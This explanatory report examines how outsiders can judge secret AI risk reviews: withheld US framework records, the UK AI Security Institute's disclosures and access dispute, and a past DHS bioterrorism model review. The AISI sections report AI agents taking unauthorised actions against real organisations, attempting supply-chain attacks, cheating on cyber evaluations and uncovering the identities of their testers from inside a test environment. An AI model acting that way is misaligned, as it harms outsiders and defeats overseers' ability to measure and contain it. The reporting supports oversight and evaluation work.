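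On 30 October the government refused all of it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite the agreement the parties had struck in September. The government's letter covered all four agencies and came with an index of 30 records, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small news site, gives the contents of the index:

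| Withheld record | Date | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers national security secrets and Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. Exemption 3 covers records that another law keeps secret, and here the government relies on the 2015 law about cyber threats. Exemption 5 protects certain internal advice, including communications with the president and with government lawyers. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims when it published its article on 6 November.

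### What an index of withheld records can establish

American lawyers call such a list a Vaughn index, after a 1973 case. It describes each withheld document and the exemption claimed for it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland has said the index must contain enough detail for a court to rule on whether the exemption applies. Judges can accept some entries and question others. According to the Department of Justice's summary of *Government Accountability & Oversight v. SEC* (2025), a case brought by a private group, the court accepted the explanation for records about a climate rule and considered other entries separately. A judge who is still unsure can ask to read the documents in private.

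The index is the best public evidence that the framework exists in writing. The framework is seven pages long and dated one day before the order's deadline. The index also contains facts that the government had not announced. Officials sent 28 messages clearing trusted partners in 12 weeks, the first five weeks before the date on the framework. They were therefore already deciding who could use a covered model while the rules were unfinished.

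The government justified withholding the 28 messages by saying that the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber director's office. This suggests that the developers proposed partners from among their own customers and the government then approved them. If so, an organisation that was not already a customer may have had little chance of getting early access, however important its computer networks were.

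The index is much weaker evidence about anything it leaves out. The four agencies searched only their own files, and only for the narrowed request. Neither the NSA, whose director decides which models are covered, nor the federal cybersecurity agency is a defendant. The index therefore can't show how many models the government has reviewed. The 28 messages could concern one model or ten. The index also lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Perhaps nobody wrote them down, but another agency may hold them or the search may have missed them.

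The only record the government identified on the programme's legal basis is the draft executive order, which predates the signed one by nine days. The agencies may have no separate legal opinion, or they may have interpreted the records request narrowly.

Two of the exemptions claimed for the framework are hard to reconcile with earlier statements. Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information, but in August an official described the framework as unclassified. The official may have been careless, only part of the text may be classified, or someone may have classified it later. Exemption 5 includes a privilege that protects advice given before a decision but generally doesn't protect the final policy. If the seven pages are the finished framework, the government would need to rely on another privilege, such as the one for communications with the president. A judge could resolve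 both points by reading the seven pages.

In the disclosure models described earlier, silence becomes more suspicious once outsiders know that the silent party holds evidence. Because of the index, the government can no longer suggest that there is no text to release, so its silence is more suspicious. But the text may not be embarrassing, since an agency may withhold a harmless document out of habit or to avoid setting a precedent.

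### De Mooy's five questions

Two days after the White House said the framework was complete, the governance consultant Michelle De Mooy proposed a way to judge it without seeing it. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), she accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release. She would judge the process by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions about it. The records released since then allow partial answers to three of these questions.

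De Mooy first asks what makes a model "covered." The order limits the category to models with advanced cyber capabilities. According to Protect Democracy's description of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the framework applies to models whose developers keep their code private. The level of capability that qualifies a model is secret. De Mooy thinks the government should publish the kinds of capability that lead to a designation and the standard of evidence, so that developers can predict before training ends whether they will face a review.

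Export law provides a precedent. For decades the US has published technical limits, such as encryption key length, so that companies know which products need permission, but has kept its assessment methods classified. The nearest equivalent for AI is a limit on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. An earlier US threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the EU uses 10²⁵. Developers can calculate a model's training compute in advance, but De Mooy warns that it is only a first screen. More efficient algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute, and further training can add dangerous skills to a model without pushing it over the threshold.

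De Mooy's second question is how long a review can last and what happens when time runs out. The order limits the government's own access to 30 days but doesn't specify when the period starts, whether officials can extend it, or whether the developer may release the model if the review isn't finished in time. She would allow release once the time runs out unless the government named a legal power to prevent it. The summer's events give little idea of normal practice. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 for about two weeks, while Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days under the separate export directive.

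The lawsuit has helped most with the third question, who gets early access and by what criteria. De Mooy wrote that roughly 100 organisations had access and that no criteria were public. The index later showed that officials were sending developers lists of approved partners and indicated where the names came from. The criteria for approval are still unknown. De Mooy calls the arrangement an industrial policy without accountability, because a firm that gets a powerful model early has an advantage over a competitor that doesn't.

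Public records show almost nothing about what a developer can do if it thinks a decision is wrong. The order has no appeal procedure and creates no enforceable rights. Participation is officially voluntary, but De Mooy argues that developers also need a written explanation of a decision and a way to appeal it to another authority. The framework may provide both, but nobody outside the government and the companies can check.

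De Mooy's last question is what the public will be told, and when. The order requires no public disclosure, and the one body that used to publish evaluations had reportedly stopped. She asks for yearly figures on the models reviewed, how long the reviews took and their outcomes, plus prompt notice whenever a review leads to a restriction. None of these figures had appeared in the order or the index.

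### Which parts need to be secret

The government's argument for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the White House says parts of the evaluation need to stay secret because national security tests could contain classified information. A list of the NSA's test tasks might reveal which software flaws the agency knows about. Developers may also stop volunteering without some assurance that officials won't leak an unreleased model or a list of customers. Protect Democracy accepts much of this, which is why it left the benchmarks out of its request.

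The case for publishing the criteria for coverage is less clear-cut. Publishing a threshold lets honest developers know what to expect, but a developer could also aim to stay just below it, for example by making little effort to elicit a model's capabilities in testing. An enemy could use a very precise threshold to learn which capabilities worry the NSA. These risks are reasons to publish broad categories and keep the exact scores secret, as De Mooy suggests. They don't justify withholding the rules on timing, appeals or the choice of partners, which don't reveal how to attack a computer.

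Yearly counts would reveal even less about the tests. But there are so few leading developers that counts could identify individual companies. If the government reported that it had reviewed one model in July and restricted it, everyone in the industry would know which one. Publishing annual totals some months late would mostly avoid this. The totals could show whether the review was operating at all, though not whether the reviewers restricted the right models. If no model had ever been restricted or changed, Congress would have a reason to ask what the programme was achieving.

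The outcomes of individual reviews matter most to users. When a review leads to a restriction, customers find out because they lose access, as Anthropic's customers did in June. Withholding the reason would protect very little beyond the technical details. A "no restriction" outcome is riskier to disclose because a company could advertise it as proof of safety, though it might only mean that the NSA found the model's cyber capabilities to be below a secret threshold.

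Another possibility is that the government has little to hide. Marcus joked that the mostly blank pages might be the policy. De Mooy, writing before the index appeared, thought the process had operated informally, with no published criteria or defined timelines. Some of the later evidence fits that view: the framework is seven pages long, the index contains no terms for GOLD EAGLE, and the only record on legal authority is a draft. But seven pages may be enough for a voluntary agreement if the detailed standards are in the NSA's classified files, so the framework's length doesn't show how thorough the review is.

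Secrecy does more damage if the review is superficial than if it is thorough, because officials and companies may rely on checks that hardly exist. Critics with different politics object to the secrecy for different reasons. Budd is worried about research and competition with China, while Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, accuses the president of failing to keep the country safe from AI. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secret terms known only to a few powerful people invite corruption and avoidable mistakes. None of them has shown that corruption occurred, and the withheld messages about trusted partners are the records most likely to show whether it did.

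### Who could inspect the review

Courts can order the release of documents, but they won't judge whether the review works. Congress, its watchdog the GAO and the inspectors general are better placed to find out, because they can examine secret material without publishing it.

Congressional committees can hold closed hearings, demand documents and issue subpoenas, so they could ask for the framework, the legal advice behind it and a list of every model reviewed. The Treasury, the Commerce Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the NSA each have an inspector general, an internal watchdog who can open an inquiry without waiting for Congress. Commerce's inspector general could compare drafts of CAISSI's evaluations with the final versions to check whether officials are altering findings, as some fear. The White House offices that hold the framework have no inspector general of their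 own, so Congress or the GAO would probably have to investigate how they chose trusted partners.

The GAO has shown with its chatbot tests that it can run its own exercises. In an audit of the review, it could sample models and check whether the NSA set its threshold before seeing the results, how long each review took, and what the developer changed afterwards. Those changes would be the closest possible measure of the review's effectiveness, particularly if developers' internal records showed which ones they had planned before the government contacted them. Such an audit would need the NSA's cooperation, and intelligence agencies have often been reluctant to open their files to the GAO.

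Several bills would create more regular oversight. De Mooy describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that would require transparency, independent audits and security testing. De Mooy also describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders after receiving a report of a serious incident. According to the Congressional Research Service, the main choice for Congress is whether to keep relying on voluntary cooperation or to require testing before release.

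Before the midterm elections, congressional oversight consisted mostly of questions. The Associated Press dates the first questions about CAISI's missing reports to August, although Budd had written in June. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes many promises by the incoming majority to investigate. It also reports a dispute over who would run the investigations, with some future committee leaders lobbying against a special AI panel that might take over part of their work.

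In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects lawmakers in the new Congress, which meets in January 2027, to ask about CAISI's current evaluations, staffing and independence. It describes one investigation as already open, into sales of AI chips to China.

The administration has meanwhile added new bodies and commitments but kept the review secret. On 4 October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. It is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord in September. The deadlines they discussed, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), all concern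 the companies' own controls and auditors.

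## How the UK AI Security Institute can be judged from outside

Unlike the US review, the UK's AISI publishes part of its work. Outsiders can check some of it directly and use AISI's posts, accounts and mistakes to help judge the rest.

### What AISI publishes and what it keeps

For its first two years, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its December 2025 post *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published at the same time, was its first public analysis of those results. The report covers more than 30 models, but techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) notes that the results are aggregated to show broad trends.

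Reporting results in aggregate protects developers but makes the findings harder to check. For example, AISI compared two models released six months apart and found a 40-fold difference in the effort its experts needed to get past the safeguards on some malicious requests. The report's summary doesn't name either model, so customers can't avoid the one with weaker safeguards and nobody else can repeat the comparison.

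AISI has also published evaluations of named models, more often in 2026 than before. Up to the end of 2025, the titles and one-line descriptions on its blog named five models it had evaluated: OpenAI's o1 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude. Between January and October 2026, they named at least six more, including Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Some, such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are open-weight models, so outsiders can repeat the tests.

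AISI's software is the most open part of its work. Its main tool, Inspect, runs tests on AI models and records what happens. AISI has also released programs for reading transcripts and for checking whether an AI agent (a model that carries out a series of actions using tools) can break out of a closed test environment. Outsiders can run this software and look for faults in it. They can't see AISI's private test tasks, or the prompts and settings AISI used on an unreleased model.

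AISI doesn't publish its full risk models, many of its pre-release findings or its advice to ministers. Its staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements, according to *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion column in Mint. If a tester thought AISI had softened a published result, outsiders might never hear about it.

### Resources and methods

AISI's resources are easy to see and have grown quickly. It had about two dozen researchers in early 2024, less than a quarter of its present technical staff. In its annual report for 2025–26, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) lists £240 million for AISI within a four-year research budget. If the money covers the same four years, that is £60 million a year, slightly less than the £66 million AISI gives as its annual funding, though the two figures may count different things.

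AISI's methods are harder to judge, but it has published some of the problems it found in them. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats may get credit for a skill it doesn't have. The same summer, AISI reported that raising the limit on how much computing power an agent could use in a test changed both the measured capability and the apparent speed of AI progress. Earlier tests with tight limits may therefore have underestimated some models.

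These posts are good evidence that AISI looks for faults in its own tests, but they don't show whether it corrected the conclusions it had already given to ministers and developers. If AISI told a minister in 2025 that a model couldn't carry out a certain attack, and later learned that the test had cut the model off too early, it should have corrected the advice. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because they can't see the original advice or any correction.

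### The July 2026 incident

In August 2026 AISI disclosed a failure in its own testing. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that AISI carried out 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July, and that agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions in ten of them (about 8%). The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it described the behaviour as sustained and directed at real people and organisations.

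AISI followed this with an update on 1 October about the security changes it had made and the work still to do. On 23 October it published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install.

Outsiders learn more from this sequence than from a general assurance that AISI's tests are safe. The account gives dates, models and counts that others could contradict, because the two developers know how their models behave and the organisations the agents tried to reach may have logs. AISI also named work it hadn't finished, so a parliamentary committee can ask in a year whether that work is done. An admission is also generally more believable than a success story, because the speaker has less to gain by inventing it.

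However, AISI may have had little choice about disclosing the incident. Its agents had acted against outsiders, any of whom could have gone to the press. AI companies had also disclosed similar incidents that summer, so the admission was less embarrassing than it would have been a year earlier. The disclosure is therefore only weak evidence that AISI would admit a mistake nobody else could detect, such as missing a dangerous capability in a confidential test.

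On 23 March, AISI published a benchmark for measuring whether agents can escape from closed test environments. On 20 April, it reported that an agent inside one of its own closed test environments had worked out AISI's name and a staff member's identity, and pieced together a timeline of some of its research, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. AISI therefore knew three months before the July incident that agents could learn more about its test environments than it intended. The April weakness may not have caused the July failure, which eWeek links to internet access, tools, credentials and reduced safeguards. But outsiders can ask what AISI changed between April and July only because it published the April result.

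AISI also investigated itself, so its finding of no real-world harm depends on how thoroughly it looked and whether it contacted everyone the agents had tried to reach. An outside investigator with access to the transcripts could settle this without publishing them.

### Whether AISI has made models safer

AISI's supporters mainly credit it with finding flaws in models that developers then fix before release. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), published when the Trends Report came out, claimed that AISI was already helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities before many people used their systems. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in a written answer that AISI's testing had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Britain's AI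 Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the number at "dozens", citing DSIT's annual report.

In the annual report, DSIT's most senior official counts the models AISI has tested and the staff it has hired, and mentions its agreements with developers, but doesn't give the number of vulnerabilities. The section on AISI's work doesn't give it either. DSIT or AISI may well have a count, but readers can't check how AISI defined a vulnerability, how serious the flaws were, or how many the developers fixed.

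The government is the source of most of these claims, although Brundage and colleagues make a similar one. A developer's system card would be stronger evidence if it described the flaw AISI reported, the developer's change, and AISI's result from testing the new version. The government's general claims don't give the model, flaw and date that a reader would need to find a matching entry in a system card. Even a matching entry would come from an interested party. The developer gains from looking cooperative and AISI gains from looking useful, so both have a reason to describe a minor repair as important.

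The number of repairs is also a poor measure of safety. AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so an attacker can often find another one. Suppose a model has 20 equally hidden flaws, any of which would let an attacker misuse it. AISI finds five and the developer fixes them all. "Five vulnerabilities fixed" would be accurate, but an attacker who searches at random would need only about a third more effort than before to find one of the remaining 15.

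The effort needed to break a safeguard is a better measure, and AISI already records it. AISI could report how long its experts took to break each model's safeguards before and after the developer received its advice. Before sharing its findings, AISI could also ask the developer which flaws it already knew about, because the developer might have made some of the improvement anyway.

It is also difficult to show that AISI's best-known evaluation had an effect. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but withheld it from the public, because it feared that the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks worldwide. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI was the only government body outside the US to test the model, and that security experts widely cited the findings AISI published six days after the announcement. Anthropic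 had already decided to withhold the model, so the publication can't have influenced that decision. AISI may have influenced Anthropic in private, but showing this would require Anthropic's internal records. Other organisations may also have strengthened their networks sooner because of the findings, which they would need to provide evidence to confirm.

Inspect's success is much easier to confirm. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, and those users can confirm this. Without Inspect, they would probably have written their own tools or used someone else's, at higher cost and with less comparable results. Inspect is AISI's best-supported achievement, although its effect on risk is indirect.

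### What auditors and Parliament have examined

DSIT's official measures are almost no use for judging AISI. The annual report puts AISI under the outcome "technology you can trust", which has a single indicator, the share of British adults who say they came across potentially harmful content or behaviour online in the past four weeks. AISI could prevent or miss a catastrophic cyberattack without changing this share, which was 63% in 2022, 68% in 2023 and 2024, and 66% in 2025.

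The report's "key achievement" for AISI is publishing the Trends Report, which is an output rather than a change in risk. None of the ten main risks DSIT listed at the end of the year was specifically about advanced AI. For most of 2025 the department worked to a delivery plan it never published, so outsiders can't compare AISI's results with any targets in it. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, DSIT no longer exists, so the next report may use different measures.

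The National Audit Office has a legal right to see government papers that outsiders can't see. Its *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025) covers the whole department and reports that the department spent £735.5 million less than planned, about 11 times AISI's annual budget. A review on this scale can reveal little about AISI's tests. But the office could take a sample of AISI's confidential findings, ask what each developer did about them, and publish only the totals.

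An auditor could also judge AISI against its original purpose. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, published in 2023 before AISI was renamed, said the aim was to keep AI progress from catching the UK and the world "off guard". The auditor could pick several developments that surprised the public, such as Mythos's hacking ability, and check whether AISI had warned ministers beforehand. This would test AISI's usefulness to government more directly than counting models or reports, though a timely warning has little value if ministers ignored it.

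Parliament has mostly examined AISI's powers. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* called AISI's work invaluable but pointed out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will get a model before release or hear about incidents, or that something will be done when its assessment differs from the company's. The committee identified ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of legal powers to access models, independently verify developers' safety claims, and stop a release.

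The first gap the committee identified also makes AISI harder to judge. The UK has not defined which harms are acceptable or set risk thresholds. If AISI finds that a model makes a certain cyberattack twice as likely to succeed, no official standard determines whether the developer should release the model, so nobody can say whether the government responded correctly.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group on data and AI, reached a similar view in a July 2026 report. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the institute's argument that AISI has built world-class technical capacity but relies on companies to volunteer and has no connection to regulatory action, which leaves a gap between identifying a risk and preventing it. The institute wants a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to provide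 models for testing, set conditions for public release, and intervene when someone identifies a harm.

Anyone can check the part of this argument about legal powers, because it doesn't depend on secret tests. The praise for AISI's technical capacity is harder to check because so much of its work is unpublished. The group had already called for legal powers before the report. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that AISI's approach was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems were safe, and asked for new legal powers and more testing of AI in the particular settings where people use it. AISI has since become much larger, which answers some doubts about its skills but gives it no more power over developers.

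A separate regulator would also have to rely on AISI for its evidence. If AISI sent only short conclusions, the regulator would have the same difficulty with AISI that regulators now have with developers. It would need the right to access AISI's transcripts and methods as well as the models.

### The access dispute of autumn 2026

The weakness of voluntary access became obvious after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the Commons committee's chair that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the US access to the model. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

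The dispute widened on 22 September, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House cyber director's office, which helps run the secret US review, had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. An unnamed senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company replied when ITPro asked for confirmation.

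In October the minister, Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan said he was confident about the testing but admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. They cite the Politico story of 24 September and a Telegraph story of 11 October about a White House reversal, which are exactly 17 days apart. The figure may therefore measure the gap between the two stories rather than the time AISI spent without the models. AISI could settle this by publishing the date it received each model.

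If the reports are right, AISI depends on the US government as well as on developers' goodwill. Anthropic and OpenAI could have wanted to keep working with AISI and still have followed a request from their own government, which had shown in June that it could block a model with export controls. AISI's agreements are with the companies and could not bind the White House. Good testing doesn't protect AISI either, since even the reason the US official gave was unrelated to the quality of its tests.

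A British law would help only partly. The committee notes that most leading developers are in the US and China, beyond the UK's legal reach. Parliament could require testing before a company offers a model to British customers. A developer facing a conflicting request from the White House might then delay its British release. British customers would not get an untested model, but attackers abroad could still use it against British networks.

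The delay would also have a drawback. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU, which has a broad AI law. The small difference suggests that regulation need not drive away most models, though the figures don't show how many of the delays AI law caused.

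The government has started to seek more power. On 19 October it proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* adds that detailed rules and a consultation with industry would follow. Smith, a critic of the amendment, reads it much more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. Separately, Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on legal powers for AISI. In mid-November Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described AISI as having no power to compel access.

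### Whether publishing more would cost AISI access

Asking AISI to publish more could make the public less safe. Developers let AISI test unreleased models voluntarily, and a company that expects embarrassing headlines may provide fewer models, or provide them later. AISI could then miss a dangerous model. It could also lose its research partnerships with companies it tests, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

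The events of 2026 don't support the strongest version of this argument. On 28 September, in the middle of the dispute, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The finding was unflattering to OpenAI, which had given AISI early access. Within weeks, the minister announced that AISI could test the newest models. Anthropic had also kept Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the US, including any that published nothing, so AISI's openness probably wasn't the reason for that refusal.

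But outsiders see only the findings that AISI chooses to publish. If a developer had threatened to withdraw over a worse finding and AISI had kept quiet, there would be no public sign of it. A developer could also punish AISI without refusing access altogether. It could stop providing versions of its models with the safeguards switched off, or cancel meetings between its testers and AISI's. A minister could still truthfully say that AISI had access.

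A developer would have good reason to object if AISI published a detailed account of a flaw in an unreleased model, but much less reason to object to yearly totals. AISI could state how many models it had tested before release, what access it had to them, how many serious flaws it reported, and how many of those had been fixed when it tested again. As with the US review, it could publish the totals some months late so that they revealed less about any one company.

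AISI could write a rule for publishing findings into its agreements before it tests a model, when neither side knows the result. A developer that had already accepted the rule would find it harder to object to a particular finding. If a developer refused the rule, AISI could still test the model and announce that it would not publish the results. Readers could then tell a withheld result from a test that never took place.

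## What happened when outsiders examined secret risk models in other fields

Governments kept risk models secret long before they began testing AI, and outsiders have sometimes managed to examine them. Three cases have enough public documents to follow: a US bioterrorism model, the UK's classified assessment of national emergencies, and the Federal Reserve's stress tests of large banks.

### The US bioterrorism model

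In 2004 the president directed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats regularly, so the government could decide which research and countermeasures to pay for. DHS finished its first assessment in January 2006. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by expected deaths from terrorist attacks, and the government classified the full report as secret.

DHS paid the National Research Council, an arm of the US National Academies, to review the method, but the Council chose the 13 panel members, most of them from universities. Their report (National Research Council, 2008) is one of the most detailed public reviews of a secret risk model.

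The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of that report, explains that the model used an event tree, which splits an attack into stages and gives each stage several possible outcomes. The tree had 17 stages. The early ones covered how often a group would attempt attacks, which target it would choose and which agent it would use, and some later ones covered whether the authorities would stop the attack. Experts gave each outcome a probability, and a computer multiplied the probabilities along every path through the tree.

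Multiplying so many probabilities produces tiny numbers. A path of seventeen steps, each with a probability of 26%, has a probability of about one in nine billion. A typical path in the DHS model had a probability of around one in ten billion and could end in tens of thousands of deaths. If it ended in 50,000 deaths, it would add 0.000005 expected deaths to its agent's total. The model added up all of an agent's paths, which numbered 1,184 for one agent and 192,928 for another.

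Five panel members objected to this in a journal commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagined experts using the method before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The experts would have given a small probability to the World Trade Center being the target and another small probability to planes being the weapon. Multiplying the two would have made the risk look insignificant.

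The multiplication isn't wrong, because the model adds up all the other paths too. The panel had a better objection, which was that the model treated terrorists' choices as random events, like earthquakes. Suppose an attack on target A would kill 1,000 people and an attack on target B would kill 900. Experts consider the two equally likely, so they expect an attack to kill 950. The government then protects A so well that an attack there would kill only 100. If the probabilities stay fixed, expected deaths fall to 500, so the protection seems to cut the risk almost in half. But terrorists who notice the protection will attack B and kill 900.

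The panel wanted the model to calculate the terrorists' choices instead of taking them from experts. The later chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, from the National Academies, describes three ways to do this. In one, the attacker takes whichever branch of the tree does the most damage. In another, the government chooses its defences first, the attacker responds, and the government then limits the damage with whatever it has bought. The third uses game theory.

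The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) disagreed in a long rebuttal, *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008). It argued that these methods amount to planning for the worst case, because they assume that terrorists know which choices will kill the most people. Even the US government couldn't always predict that after a decade of modelling. DHS also said that intelligence analysts had considered how terrorists think when estimating the probabilities. However, the panel had read documents suggesting that most of the experts who supplied probabilities worked for Battelle, the contractor that built the model. Both accounts may be right if different people supplied different probabilities, but nobody can check this from the published papers.

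Both sides had a point about how to model terrorists. Assuming fixed probabilities of attack exaggerates the benefit of a defence that attackers can avoid, while assuming perfectly informed attackers exaggerates the danger. The cyber risk models described earlier have the first problem, since a criminal group that loses access to one AI model may use another.

### How the panel's verdict changed

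The panel first met for two days in August 2006, when DHS staff and contractors presented the model. In November it issued an interim report that called the method "adequate but incomplete" and mostly consistent with accepted practice. The final report advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected the faults in it.

The panel said its view had changed because it had since received the full secret report. It had also visited Battelle, interviewed the people who ran the model, and asked DHS for a complete mathematical description, which the secret report did not contain.

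DHS did not accept this explanation. Its security records showed that it had sent the report to the panel's chair, one other member and the Academies' headquarters on 16 October 2006. DHS said this was at least three months before the interim report, which it dated to early 2007. But the panel had issued the interim report electronically in November, so two of its 13 members had had the DHS-supplied report for only a few weeks.

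DHS had a stronger argument about the substance, because the panel had known since its first meeting how the model treated terrorists and had still called the method adequate. So the panel had probably changed its mind in part about facts it already had. But it could hardly have found all the mathematical problems from presentations. An AI regulator that knows a test only from a developer's slides is in the same position as the panel when it wrote its interim report.

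### The errors the panel found

The clearest mathematical error concerned repeated attacks. Suppose terrorists have carried out one successful attack and will continue until the authorities stop them. If each further attack has a probability *p* of succeeding, the expected number of successful attacks is:

1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

The DHS model used 1 + *p* ÷ (1 + *p*)² instead. If *p* is 0.9, the right answer is 10, but the model gave 1.25. The panel pointed out the mistake when it visited Battelle in October 2006. An easy check had exposed it. If every attack succeeds, the number of attacks should be infinite, but the formula still gave 1.25. Battelle later presented a new formula, which gave 91 instead of 10, again for *p* = 0.9.

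The model multiplied the deaths from one attack by this number, so the error could have changed the model's results tenfold. The size of the error depends on *p*. The panel chose 0.9 as an illustration and did not claim that DHS had used such a value. If *p* is 0.1, the right answer is 1.11 and the model's formula gives 1.08, a difference of less than 3%.

DHS admitted to only one mistake in the assessment and said the mistake hadn't affected the results. If DHS meant this formula, the claim is plausible for low values of *p*, but a reader would need the secret values to check it. DHS also said it had shown the panel in April 2006 that the mistake was harmless, but the panel didn't exist until that August.

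Readers also couldn't recover the actual risks from the report. DHS divided each agent's risk by the total for all agents, so that the results added up to 1, and left out the total. Suppose three agents are expected to cause 300, 150 and 50 deaths. The report would show 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If better detection then cut each agent's expected deaths by two-thirds, the report would show the same numbers, and a minister couldn't tell that the improvement had worked. The panel wrote that the missing total made it impossible to reproduce a result.

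DHS replied that it had explained the calculation and that its main customer, the White House Homeland Security Council, wanted only relative risks. It added that anyone running the model could remove the step at "a push of a button", but readers of its report could not do this. Secrecy did not justify leaving out the original figures either, because both they and the adjusted figures would have been classified.

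The panel also found the model much more complicated than it needed to be. Experts had to give a range of probabilities for each outcome, and the computer sampled from each range 500 times. If an expert thinks a probability is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the expected number of deaths is the same as if the expert had said 20%. The panel showed that these averages were enough to calculate all the results DHS reported.

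The panel's criticism of the model of how disease spreads was weaker. It said the model needed data that didn't exist for any of the agents. According to DHS, the panel had reviewed the wrong model, a proposal for the 2008 assessment that staff had presented in February 2007. The 2006 assessment had used that type of model for only six contagious agents. DHS also found that parts of the panel's draft closely followed an email from Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, who wrote that he had spent only an hour on the work. The final report thanked Lipsitch for letting the panel paraphrase him and kept the criticism.

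DHS also complained that the panel had ignored a simpler parallel analysis that had confirmed 75% to 80% of the rankings, and most of the 1,800 pages of appendices it had received on a disc. If so, the panel lacked time or attention rather than access. An AI auditor who receives thousands of test transcripts could easily have the same problem.

### What DHS did about the review

DHS received the panel's draft in January 2008, officially to check it for classified information, but it also disputed the findings. The Council published the report that September, 16 months after the panel finished deliberating.

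The rebuttal quotes the draft, which differs from the published report. The draft said that a decision model designed by the panel's chair "resolves all of the major deficiencies" of the DHS assessment, but the published report says only that it "has the potential to resolve" them. The draft also said the assessment "does not consider intelligent adversaries", which became a statement that it does not "properly model" them. The Council acknowledged revising a few statements after the security review because people might misinterpret them. DHS's objections probably prompted these changes, which made the report more accurate. The panel kept its main recommendation, but an agency could use the same power to delay or weaken valid criticism.

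The panel was also not fully independent. Its chair, Gregory Parnell, stood to gain professionally if DHS adopted his model, which he had been presenting at conferences. Few people understood the subject well enough to judge the DHS model, and the panel and DHS turned to some of the same experts. DHS commissioned a note from the risk analyst Detlof von Winterfeldt, who had earlier provided input at the panel's meetings. A DHS letter of May 2008 listed other experts, including Vicki Bier, who had reviewed the panel's draft for the Council, and John Garrick, who had overseen that review.

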